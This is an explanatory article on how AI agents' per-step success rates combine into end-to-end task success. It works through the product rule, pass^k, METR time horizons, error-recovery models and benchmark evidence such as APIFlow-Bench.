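# How reliability compounds across the steps of AI tasks, and how the difficulty of those steps is distributed

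## What are subtasks, success rates and difficulty in an AI task?

An AI system can do most parts of a long task correctly and still rarely finish the whole task. How often it finishes depends on how reliable it is at each part and on how hard the parts are. Office work gives a simple example. Suppose that a company asks an AI system to close last month's supplier accounts, and that the job has these 20 parts:

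1. Log in to the accounting system.
2. Download the month's bank statement.
3. Collect 40 supplier invoices from a shared mailbox.
4. Copy the supplier, date and amount of each invoice into a spreadsheet.
5. Delete duplicates.
6. Convert foreign amounts into dollars.
7. Match each invoice to its purchase order.
8. Match each bank payment to an invoice.
9. List the unpaid invoices.
10. List the invoices that exceed their purchase order.
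11. Decide from the contracts which of those increases the company must accept.
12. Write to the suppliers whose increases it may refuse.
13. Charge each cost to a department.
14. Set aside costs that belong to the next month.
15. Work out the recoverable sales tax.
16. Enter the totals in the ledger.
17. Reconcile the ledger with the bank balance.
18. Fill in the monthly report.
19. Explain the largest change since the month before.
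20. Send the report to the finance director.

An error in any of them leaves the accounts wrong or unfinished. A competent bookkeeper new to the company would need about four hours for the job. The example is invented, but tests of this size exist. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on workflows of up to 20 dependent parts on simulated web services.

### Agents and subtasks

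The AI system in the example is an *agent*, which is a language model plus a scaffold, the software through which the model uses tools. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, used a basic scaffold for most models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools in this scaffold, so the team gave it a different one, in which the model proposes six commands and scores each before the scaffold runs the best. A success rate therefore describes a model and a scaffold together.

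A *subtask* is a part of a task that a grader can judge right or wrong by itself. Small, similar subtasks are usually called *steps*. The accounts job can be divided into subtasks in more than one way. An analyst could split subtask 4 into 40 subtasks, one for each invoice, for a total of 59. An attempt in which the agent misreads one invoice would then score 58 out of 59 (98%) instead of 19 out of 20 (95%) for the same work, though the attempt as a whole fails under either division.

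The number of checkpoints per task varies widely between benchmarks. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) has three to five, while *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, averages 27.25. Both grade the state of the files and programs at the end and accept the checkpoints in any order. The wealth-management benchmark also gives "make-good" credit. If the final spreadsheet is correct, the grader credits the earlier checkpoint for reading the inputs, even if the agent's log lacks the expected keyword.

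Wan and colleagues were stricter about what they accepted as a subtask. Their grader had to fail an agent that did nothing, pass a reference solution, and fail a copy of that solution with corrupted evidence. A test model then had to solve the subtask in at least three of ten attempts. Even so, successful runs on the 20-subtask workflows needed a median of only 14 tool calls, because an efficient agent could skip earlier work that the end result did not depend on. A workflow described as having 20 subtasks therefore may not give an agent 20 separate chances to fail.

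METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a task as a coherent unit of work that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. Under this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The accounts job is one task because its later subtasks use the results of earlier ones.

### Partial credit and whole tasks

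Suppose the agent attempts the accounts five times and gets 20, 19, 20, 18 and 19 subtasks right. That is 96 of 100 subtasks, so its average share is 96%. Only two of the five attempts are entirely correct, so its *end-to-end success rate* is 40%. A reader who mistakes the average share for the end-to-end success rate will badly overrate the agent.

Published scores sit at various points between the two. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of workplace scenarios, reports the plain average share of checkpoints completed. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates office work, reports full completion and also a blended score:

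partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

If each subtask is worth equal points, the five attempts at the accounts average 68% under this formula (own arithmetic). The same attempts therefore score 96%, 68% or 40%, depending on the scoring rule.

Other scoring rules treat some checkpoints as critical. In the benchmark Mind2Web 2, failing one critical checkpoint makes the whole score zero. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a later benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, describes an attempt that made real progress but would score zero under that rule, and uses a softer formula that gives such attempts some credit.

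The argument for partial credit is that pass/fail scoring discards information. As *OSWorld 2.0* points out, it gives the same zero to an agent that makes no progress and to one that misses only a final check. That difference matters much more to someone trying to improve an agent than to the finance director, since a report with one wrong total may take as much work to repair as a report with three. The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, Opus had the highest rate of full passes on multi-turn tasks, but under one of two AI judges Gemini had the higher average with partial credit, 0.571 against 0.566. With only 25 tasks in that setting, the gap is too small to show which model is better.

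All-or-nothing scoring can also mislead, because the check behind a pass may miss mistakes. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested customer-service agents on simulated shop and airline requests. They multiplied two marks, each 0 or 1: one for leaving the database in exactly the right state and one for telling the customer everything necessary. They acknowledged that an agent could earn both marks while breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return that the customer had never confirmed.

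### Success on repeated attempts

An agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday, because language models choose their words partly at random. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report one or more of three measures. For a task at which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others, they come out as follows (own arithmetic):

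| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one attempt succeeds | 0.9 | 90% |
| pass@5 | at least one of five attempts succeeds | 1 − 0.1⁵ | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | all five attempts succeed | 0.9⁵ | 59% |

The general forms are pass@k and pass^k, for any number of attempts k. Programmers adopted pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the one program that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, which has to go right every time. Pass^k also suits the accounts job, because nobody in the finance office can tell which of five reports is correct without redoing much of the work, and the office wants to know whether the accounts will come out right five months in a row.

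How much models appear to differ depends on the measure of success. Across the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested, the gap between the best and worst models was only seven percentage points for success in at least one of five attempts, but 44 points for success in all five.

Evaluators estimate these measures from a limited number of trials. If c of a task's n trials succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). With nine successes in ten trials, the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%, because half of all possible sets of five trials include the one failure. If the true success rate is 90%, estimates from many batches of ten trials would average 59%, the true pass^5, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off.

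Both measures are averages over tasks, so agents with the same pass@1 can score differently on them. If an agent always completes nine of ten tasks and never completes the tenth, its pass@1 is 90%, as before, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are also 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. The results in *τ-bench* lie between these extremes. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded at about 61% of retail requests on a single attempt. If every request had carried the same 61% chance, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time (own arithmetic). The measured pass^8 was about 25%, which means that some requests were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard.

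### Human time and the time horizon

METR compares tasks of different sizes by their *human time*, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the same tasks the agents attempted. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Researchers estimate the human time of tasks that have no usable timing.

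How long a task takes a human depends heavily on who does it. On a handful of real repairs to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's time figures reflect the contractor's situation, so the bookkeeper in the running example is new to the company.

METR then scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the team sets a threshold at the level of human performance. A METR note of March 2026 describes a suite of about 230 tasks, which each model attempts about eight times. For each agent the analysts then fit a curve:

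success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time of the task. The value h is the agent's 50% *time horizon*: when t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the predicted success rate is one half. A larger h moves the whole curve towards longer tasks. The slope b governs how sharply success falls as tasks grow. For an agent with a horizon of two hours, the curve gives these values (own arithmetic):

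| Human time of the task | Success if b = 1 | Success if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve passes through 80%. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/b), which gives the table's values of 30 minutes for the shallow slope and one hour for the steep one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1 (own arithmetic). Analysts dispute whether this curve has the right shape, but the method does not depend on that formula.

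A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not, as people often assume, how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR reports that the agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

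A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an agent's horizon for bookkeeping could be very different. As of the March note, none of the tasks exceeded 30 hours, and by May METR was calling any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

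### Difficulty

Human time stands in for something that nobody can observe directly, namely how hard a task is for an AI system. The usual tool for estimating this comes from exam scoring. *Item response theory* gives each candidate an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference between them. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the formula is:

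success = 1 / (1 + e^(d−a))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. When ability is two units higher, it is 88%, and when ability is two units lower, it is 12%. Suppose the accounts agent has an ability of 3, logging in has a difficulty of −2, and the decision about the contracts has a difficulty of 2.5. The agent then logs in successfully 99.3% of the time and makes the right decision 62% of the time (own arithmetic, with invented difficulties). Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together, from a table of which candidates passed which questions. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

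METR's curve is related to this model. Kwa and colleagues fixed the difficulty of each task in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, which makes an agent's ability the logarithm of its horizon. They can therefore state ability in hours, and one agent's result doesn't depend on which other agents took the test. The method assumes that tasks that take humans the same time are about equally hard for AI systems.

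Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data to estimate the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also found that an agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas a model like METR's, which treats attempts as independent, would predict about 60%. Human time therefore leaves out much of what determines whether a particular agent can do a particular task.

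Individual tasks can depart far from the pattern. One repair to METR's software required writing simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes, but the models that Kwa and colleagues tried never completed it in 30 runs. A contractor needed an hour and a half, so much of the difficulty probably lay in not knowing the project. The accounts job may well include a subtask like this. Copying 40 invoices is tedious for a bookkeeper but probably easy for an agent. Working out which price increases a contract allows might take a person only ten minutes, yet the agent might fail at it every month.

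To predict how often the agent will close the accounts, we need to know how its success rates on the 20 subtasks combine into a success rate for the whole job. We also need to know how difficulty is distributed across those subtasks and across all the jobs the office might give the agent.

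## What follows if every step can fail independently?

The simplest way to combine the agent's success rates on the 20 subtasks is to multiply them. This is correct under the *independent-step model*, which assumes that each step fails by chance, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the others, and that any failed step makes the whole task fail.

### The product rule

Suppose that the agent matches invoices to purchase orders correctly in 95% of attempts and sets aside next month's costs correctly in 80%. Out of 100 attempts, 95 get the matching right. If the agent handles next month's costs as well in those 95 attempts as in the other five, then 80% of the 95, or 76, get both right. For n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives:

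end-to-end success rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a task has n independent steps that must all succeed, and each has the same success rate p, the task's success rate is p^n. Independence lets an analyst test each subtask separately and multiply the success rates. Without it, each step's rate would have to come from attempts in which all the earlier steps had succeeded.

The table shows p^n for several step rates and task lengths (own arithmetic):

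| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

If steps fail independently, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes a 20-step job about 36% of the time. An agent with a 1% error rate finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time, and so does one with a 0.1% error rate on a 1,000-step job, because both make one error per attempt on average. To finish nine times out of ten, an agent would need to get about 99.5% of steps right on a 20-step job and 99.99% on a 1,000-step job.

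For an agent that gets 96% of subtasks right, the product rule predicts a success rate of 0.96²⁰, or 44%, on a task with 20 subtasks. This is close to the 40% success rate in the five attempts described earlier. The rule also predicts that most failed attempts will contain only one error, since 37% of all attempts would contain exactly one and 19% would contain more (own arithmetic).

The rate p depends on how the task is divided. If the analyst splits the accounts into 59 subtasks and still uses 96%, the prediction drops to 9%, although the work hasn't changed. Smaller steps are easier to get right, and a rate of 98.6% on each of the 59 would give the original 44%.

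### From missiles to generated text

Engineers know the product rule as Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on German and later American missiles. It applies to parts in series, meaning parts that must all work. Two such parts with reliabilities of 95% and 80% make a system with a reliability of 76%, which is lower than that of either part. If engineers give the weaker part an identical backup that fails independently, the part and its backup both fail only 4% of the time, and the system's reliability rises to 91% (own arithmetic).

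Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the rule to language models at a New York University debate in March 2023. Language models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each based on the tokens before it. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) drew all possible answers as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability q of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − q)^n.

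With a 1% error rate per token, half of all answers would contain an error by the 69th token, and only 0.7% of 500-token answers would be entirely correct (own arithmetic). LeCun concluded that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign. In his posts about the 2023 debate, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he accepted that training could reduce the error rate but said it could not remove the exponential decline. He was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

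The argument depends on the assumptions that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that an answer that leaves the tree of correct answers never returns to it. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

Fridman asked LeCun whether the model might be drawn toward the truth, since its training data presumably contains a lot of it. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the questions people commonly ask, perhaps 80% of them, but that the rest are too varied to cover. This is a reason to expect more errors on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't show that a model will fail to correct the errors it makes.

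### Corrections and harmless errors

The standard reply to LeCun is that models can correct their errors and that many errors do no harm. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* made the first point by noting that models reason in writing before they answer. A model can write down a wrong result and then correct it, so the probability of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attribute the comment to the essayist Gwern.

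Even a modest ability to recover from errors can keep an agent's chance of being on track from falling toward zero as a task gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back on track. If an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 10% chance per step of recovering, its chance of being on track settles at 10/(10 + 1), or 91%, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. Without recovery, its chance of being on track after 1,000 steps would be 0.004% (own arithmetic).

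This calculation counts an attempt as a success if it ends on track, which is reasonable only for errors that the agent can undo. In the accounts job, the agent can correct a spreadsheet before entering the totals, but it can't unsend a letter to a supplier. The agent also has to notice the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models are poor at correcting themselves without outside feedback.

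Another participant in the forum discussion defended LeCun's conclusion for a different reason. Models learn from text that people wrote, and people rarely make the kind of mistakes models make. For example, a model writing chess commentary may say that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then choose its next moves as if the queen were gone. As its mistakes accumulate, the model has to continue from text less and less like anything in its training. This participant agreed that written reasoning refutes the claim that factual errors can only increase, but still expected the text to drift away from human writing. The post's author answered that a text can differ greatly from what a person would have written and still make sense. They disagreed about how well models cope with unfamiliar text, which the formula doesn't address.

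Harmless errors are the main concern of Arbuzov and colleagues. In the accounts job, a clumsy phrase in the letter to a supplier does no damage, whereas one wrong digit in an amount can spoil the report. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens are "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and that errors elsewhere become very rare as the text supplies more context. Their formula gives the two groups separate error rates:

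success = (1 − error rate on key tokens)^k × (1 − error rate on other tokens)^(n−k)

Suppose only k of an answer's n tokens are key, and errors in the others never matter. If k is 9% of n and the error rate on key tokens is 1%, a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens and a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% if every token were key. If the share stays at 9%, a 10,000-token answer has 900 key tokens and a 0.01% chance, so the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly (own arithmetic).

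To avoid an exponential decline in accuracy, Arbuzov and colleagues need the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. They suggest that even a book-length argument may involve a limited number of critical decisions. If the number grew with the square root of length, the 10,000-token answer in the example would be correct 6% of the time. If it stopped growing at 90, the rate would stay at 40% (own arithmetic). But their best evidence is a measurement that a "small and stable" share of tokens in ordinary text, about 9%, are key. With a stable share, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text, so the decline remains exponential. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so slower growth remains a hypothesis.

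LeCun's formula also sets no maximum length for a correct output, even if one accepts both of his assumptions. Half of all 100,000-token outputs would be entirely correct if the error rate were about seven per million tokens (own arithmetic), though a rate that low would be hard to achieve.

### What a more reliable step is worth

The same forum discussion includes a complaint that halving a model's error rate, a great achievement in itself, merely doubles the length of text it can write coherently. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and see good news in it. They ask how long a task can be if the agent is to complete it at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore:

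length = ln(s) / ln(p)

Rounded to the nearest step, the formula gives these lengths (own arithmetic):

| Success rate per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

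The task length in each row is about ten times the one above, because the error rate falls by a factor of ten each time and length is roughly inversely proportional to it. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to a one-step test score, but it raises success from 90% to 99% on a ten-step task and from 0.004% to 37% on a 1,000-step task.

Progress can therefore appear to slow on a short test even while the length of task an agent can handle grows steadily. Sinha and colleagues calculate how the success rate per step must rise for the task length at 50% success to keep doubling at regular intervals. Starting from a rate of 50% per step, successive doublings require 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99% (calculated here from their formula). The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, while the sixth requires about one. Sinha and colleagues suggest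 that short tests may understate the value of further investment in AI if an agent's economic value depends on the length of the tasks it can complete.

Errors in measuring the step rate change the formula's result as much as real improvements of the same size. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 test steps in a row without an error, so a perfect score on such a test can't show whether an agent can manage about 70 steps or about 700. Sinha and colleagues also present the formula only as an illustration, because their experiments found that step accuracy changes during a task.

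### A constant chance of failure per minute

Most real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measured their length in human time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is a constant-hazard model, since statisticians use *hazard rate* to mean the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far.

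Call the hazard rate λ. If we cut a task of t minutes into m short slices, the agent fails in each slice with a probability of about λt/m, and its chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λt/m)^m. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is 2.718. The success rate reaches one half when t equals ln(2)/λ, or about 0.693/λ. That length is the agent's *half-life*, h, and it is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. The model then becomes:

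success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a two-hour half-life has a hazard rate of about 0.6% per minute, and it would complete the four-hour accounts job 25% of the time. This prediction doesn't depend on how many subtasks the job is divided into, because shorter subtasks have proportionally lower risks of failure.

All the other horizons follow from the half-life. The horizon at success rate s is h × ln(s)/ln(0.5), which gives fixed ratios (own arithmetic):

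| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 10 seconds |

Ord combined these ratios with METR's 2025 estimate that horizons were doubling every seven months. On that trend, agents would reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take another two years. If horizons doubled every four months instead, the four-year delay would shrink to about two years (own arithmetic).

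To test the idea, Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well as METR's curves overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he did no formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes and the 80% horizon at 15. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But a constant hazard rate implies that the 50% horizon is only 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whereas it was four to six times as long across METR's models. Because the discrepancy is always in the same direction, it is harder to attribute to noise.

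Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents fail at long tasks because these tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, failing any one subtask ruins the whole, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the same curve could arise even if chance played no part in whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose each minute of a task's length adds the same small risk that the task contains something the agent can never do. Average success would still fall exponentially with length, yet repeating a task would always give the same result. A curve averaged over tasks can't distinguish these two explanations, and METR's data contain many tasks on which an agent's attempts all succeeded or all failed.

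METR's human testers did not fit the constant-hazard model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where the model predicts about 0.4% (own arithmetic). Ord's essay gives 6.25%, apparently because he halved the success rate at some doublings of task length instead of squaring it, as his model requires. The gap between the model and the human results is therefore wider than he reported.

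People may be better at repairing their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human curve mixes people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard rate. If half the people in a group have a half-life of one hour and the other half eight hours, the group succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours. On eight-hour tasks it succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 10% for a single person whose half-life is 2.4 hours (own arithmetic), because nearly all the successes at that length come from the more able half. A mixture of tasks with different hazard rates could flatten an AI agent's curve in the same way.

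Ord left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task, whether a formal test would favour the exponential, and whether people and agents really differ. In February 2026 Ord added a note to the essay saying agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all, because new analysis showed the rate declining as tasks go on.

### Assumptions that evidence must test

The calculations above depend on four assumptions, and real agents could violate any of them:

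1. Independence. An agent that gets each of 20 subtasks right 96% of the time could have an end-to-end success rate anywhere between 20% and 96%. The rate is 96% if all the errors fall in the same few attempts, and 20% if no attempt contains more than one error. The product rule's 44% is correct only if errors are spread by chance (own arithmetic).

2. Constant step reliability. Suppose that an agent gets 99.9% of its first 50 steps right but only 98% of the next 50. A test that stopped after 50 steps would predict a 90% success rate on the 100-step task, and the true rate would be 35% (own arithmetic).

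3. No recovery. If agents can't repair their errors, success should keep falling towards zero as tasks get longer, whereas with recovery it may level off. Miranda proposes fitting both curves to the results of models working with an automatic checker, but reports no results.

4. Equal difficulty. An average step rate can conceal one subtask that the agent often gets wrong. If it makes the right decision about the contracts only 62% of the time, it can't close the accounts more often than that, however reliable it is at the other 19 subtasks.

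## Do agents succeed as often as the product of their subtask success rates predicts?

Agents sometimes complete long tasks far more often than the product of their subtask success rates predicts, and sometimes far less often. In the most detailed test on agent work, 19 models completed 74% of 20-subtask chains, while the product predicted 41%. On chained mathematics problems, several models fell well short of the prediction. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers built and graded these tests.

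### What a fair test needs

A fair test measures the same subtasks alone and in a chain, with the same model, scaffold and grading. For the accounts job, a researcher would give the agent a correct spreadsheet and ask it only to match invoices to purchase orders. She would test the other 19 subtasks the same way, each with correct inputs, and multiply the 20 success rates. Then she would have the agent attempt the whole job many times and compare the product with the share of attempts in which all 20 subtasks pass the same checks.

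Many benchmarks of long tasks don't measure how often agents complete the same subtasks on their own. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined existing desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks and kept the original graders. When GPT-5.5 received a whole chain in one prompt, it completed 49% of the individual tasks but only 15% of the chains. However, the 49% was measured within the chains, and, as Siu and colleagues point out, the model's published score on single tasks covers a different selection of tasks. Their results therefore can't show whether the agent completed chains more or less often than the product of its standalone success rates predicts.

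Averaging step success rates across models before applying the product rule can also make its prediction too low. Suppose that one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 80%, and that the product rule holds exactly for both. On 20-step tasks they succeed 82% and 1% of the time, an average of 41%. A researcher who averages the step rates first gets 89.5%, which predicts a success rate of only 11% (own arithmetic). The models would then seem to succeed more often than the product rule predicts. The researcher can avoid this error by calculating each model's predicted success rate separately and then averaging the results.

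### Chains that beat the prediction

*APIFlow-Bench* comes closest to a fair test on agent work. Each of its 13 "worlds" has its own storyline and a simulated set of APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. In one subtask, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, find the current version of the service and return the latest reading with its reference number. Older versions of the service supply wrong numbers, so the answer shows whether the agent made the right request.

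Wan and colleagues tested agents on each subtask alone and on chains, in which the agent starts at the beginning of the storyline and receives one compressed goal. Eleven of the 13 worlds have 20 subtasks each, and the other two have five and 14. Each of the 19 models attempted every task five times, for a total of about 44,000 runs.

Across all models, agents passed 92.9% of single subtasks. To predict success on chains of subtasks, Wan and colleagues multiplied the single-subtask rates separately for each model and world. For two-subtask chains, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical, at about 84%. For 20-subtask chains, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but agents succeeded 74.4% of the time. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, which implies a success rate of about 35% on 20-subtask chains, but it completed 88.9% of them.

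These chain results leave out two of the eleven full-length worlds because no model passed their 20-subtask chains. In those worlds, the grader checked intermediate steps that the compressed instructions didn't mention, although a reference solution passed. Excluding chains that every model failed raises the observed success rate. With both worlds included, the rate is 60.9%, still well above the 41.4% predicted for the other nine.

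Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. One is selective grading. The grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can pass without completing all 20 subtasks. Selective grading alone could explain the gap. A prediction of 41.4% over 20 subtasks corresponds to about 95.7% per subtask, and at that rate an agent would complete seven independent subtasks 74% of the time (own arithmetic). The product rule would therefore fit if the average chain required only about seven of its subtasks.

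This is plausible because successful runs made few tool calls, as mentioned earlier, and because the grader enforced intermediate steps most strictly in the worlds that no model passed. But the instructions in those worlds left out some requirements, so the failures don't show how agents would do under strict grading with clear instructions.

The other reason is correlated competence. A model that copes with the early part of a world tends to cope with the later part too, so its failures are concentrated in a few attempts. Wan and colleagues don't estimate how much of the 33-point gap each reason explains. That would require agents to carry out all 20 subtasks in every run, with a grader checking each one as it did in the single tests.

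The size of the gap is also uncertain. The 74.4% comes from 855 runs in only nine worlds, and all the runs in one world share the same obstacles, so it is much less precise than a rate from 855 separate worlds would be. Two of the nine worlds produced about three-quarters of the failures, and a different nine could have given a rather different rate. For GPT-5.5 alone, the 90% confidence interval over all eleven full-length worlds is 45.5% to 90.9%.

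Wan and colleagues work at Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs and runs a public leaderboard based on the benchmark. Postman gains if people use the benchmark, but it has no obvious stake in whether success rates multiply. It has also published the tasks, the answer keys and nearly all the transcripts, so outsiders can check the result. A more specific concern is that one company's models generated the worlds and screened the subtasks, and were also among those tested. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured that company's models, though GPT-5.5, from a different company, did best on the longest chains.

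### How correlation raises success

Correlated competence raises the success rate because it concentrates errors in fewer tasks. Suppose an agent does the accounts for 100 months, and gets the matching wrong in ten of them and the sales tax wrong in ten. If the errors are independent, on average one month contains both, so 19 months contain at least one error and 81 are correct. If difficult months cause both kinds of error, five months might contain both. Then 15 months contain an error and 85 are correct, even though the agent is no better at either subtask (own arithmetic).

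For two subtasks with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is:

success at both = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between the two results. It is zero when they are independent and positive when they tend to be right or wrong together. With both rates at 90%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.44 gives the 85% in the example. The number of months with both results correct can range from 80, if no month contains both errors (r = −0.11), to 90, if all the errors fall in the same ten months (r = 1). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves, without assuming independence, that the chance of getting both right can't exceed the success rate of either one.

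By contrast, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks and attribute the faster fall to positive correlation between errors. Qwen3 30B, for instance, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task amounts to four short ones, as they assumed, the product rule predicts success on 33% of long tasks, but the model succeeded on 22.2%.

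The other models mostly point the other way. The ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, whereas 76.3% to the fourth power is 34%. That calculation averages before multiplying, so it makes the prediction too low. The table instead applies the exponent to each model's own rate and then averages (own arithmetic from the published rates):

| Task length | Human time | Predicted from short tasks | Average success |
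|---|---|---|---|
| Short | up to 5 minutes | – | 76.3% |
| Medium | 5 to 30 minutes | 62% (squared) | 59.8% |
| Long | 30 to 120 minutes | 46% (fourth power) | 50.5% |
| Very long | 120 minutes or more | – | 52.1% |

Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, some only slightly, and eight did better than predicted on long ones. Average success rose slightly from long to very long tasks. These averages don't support a general claim that success falls faster than the product rule predicts.

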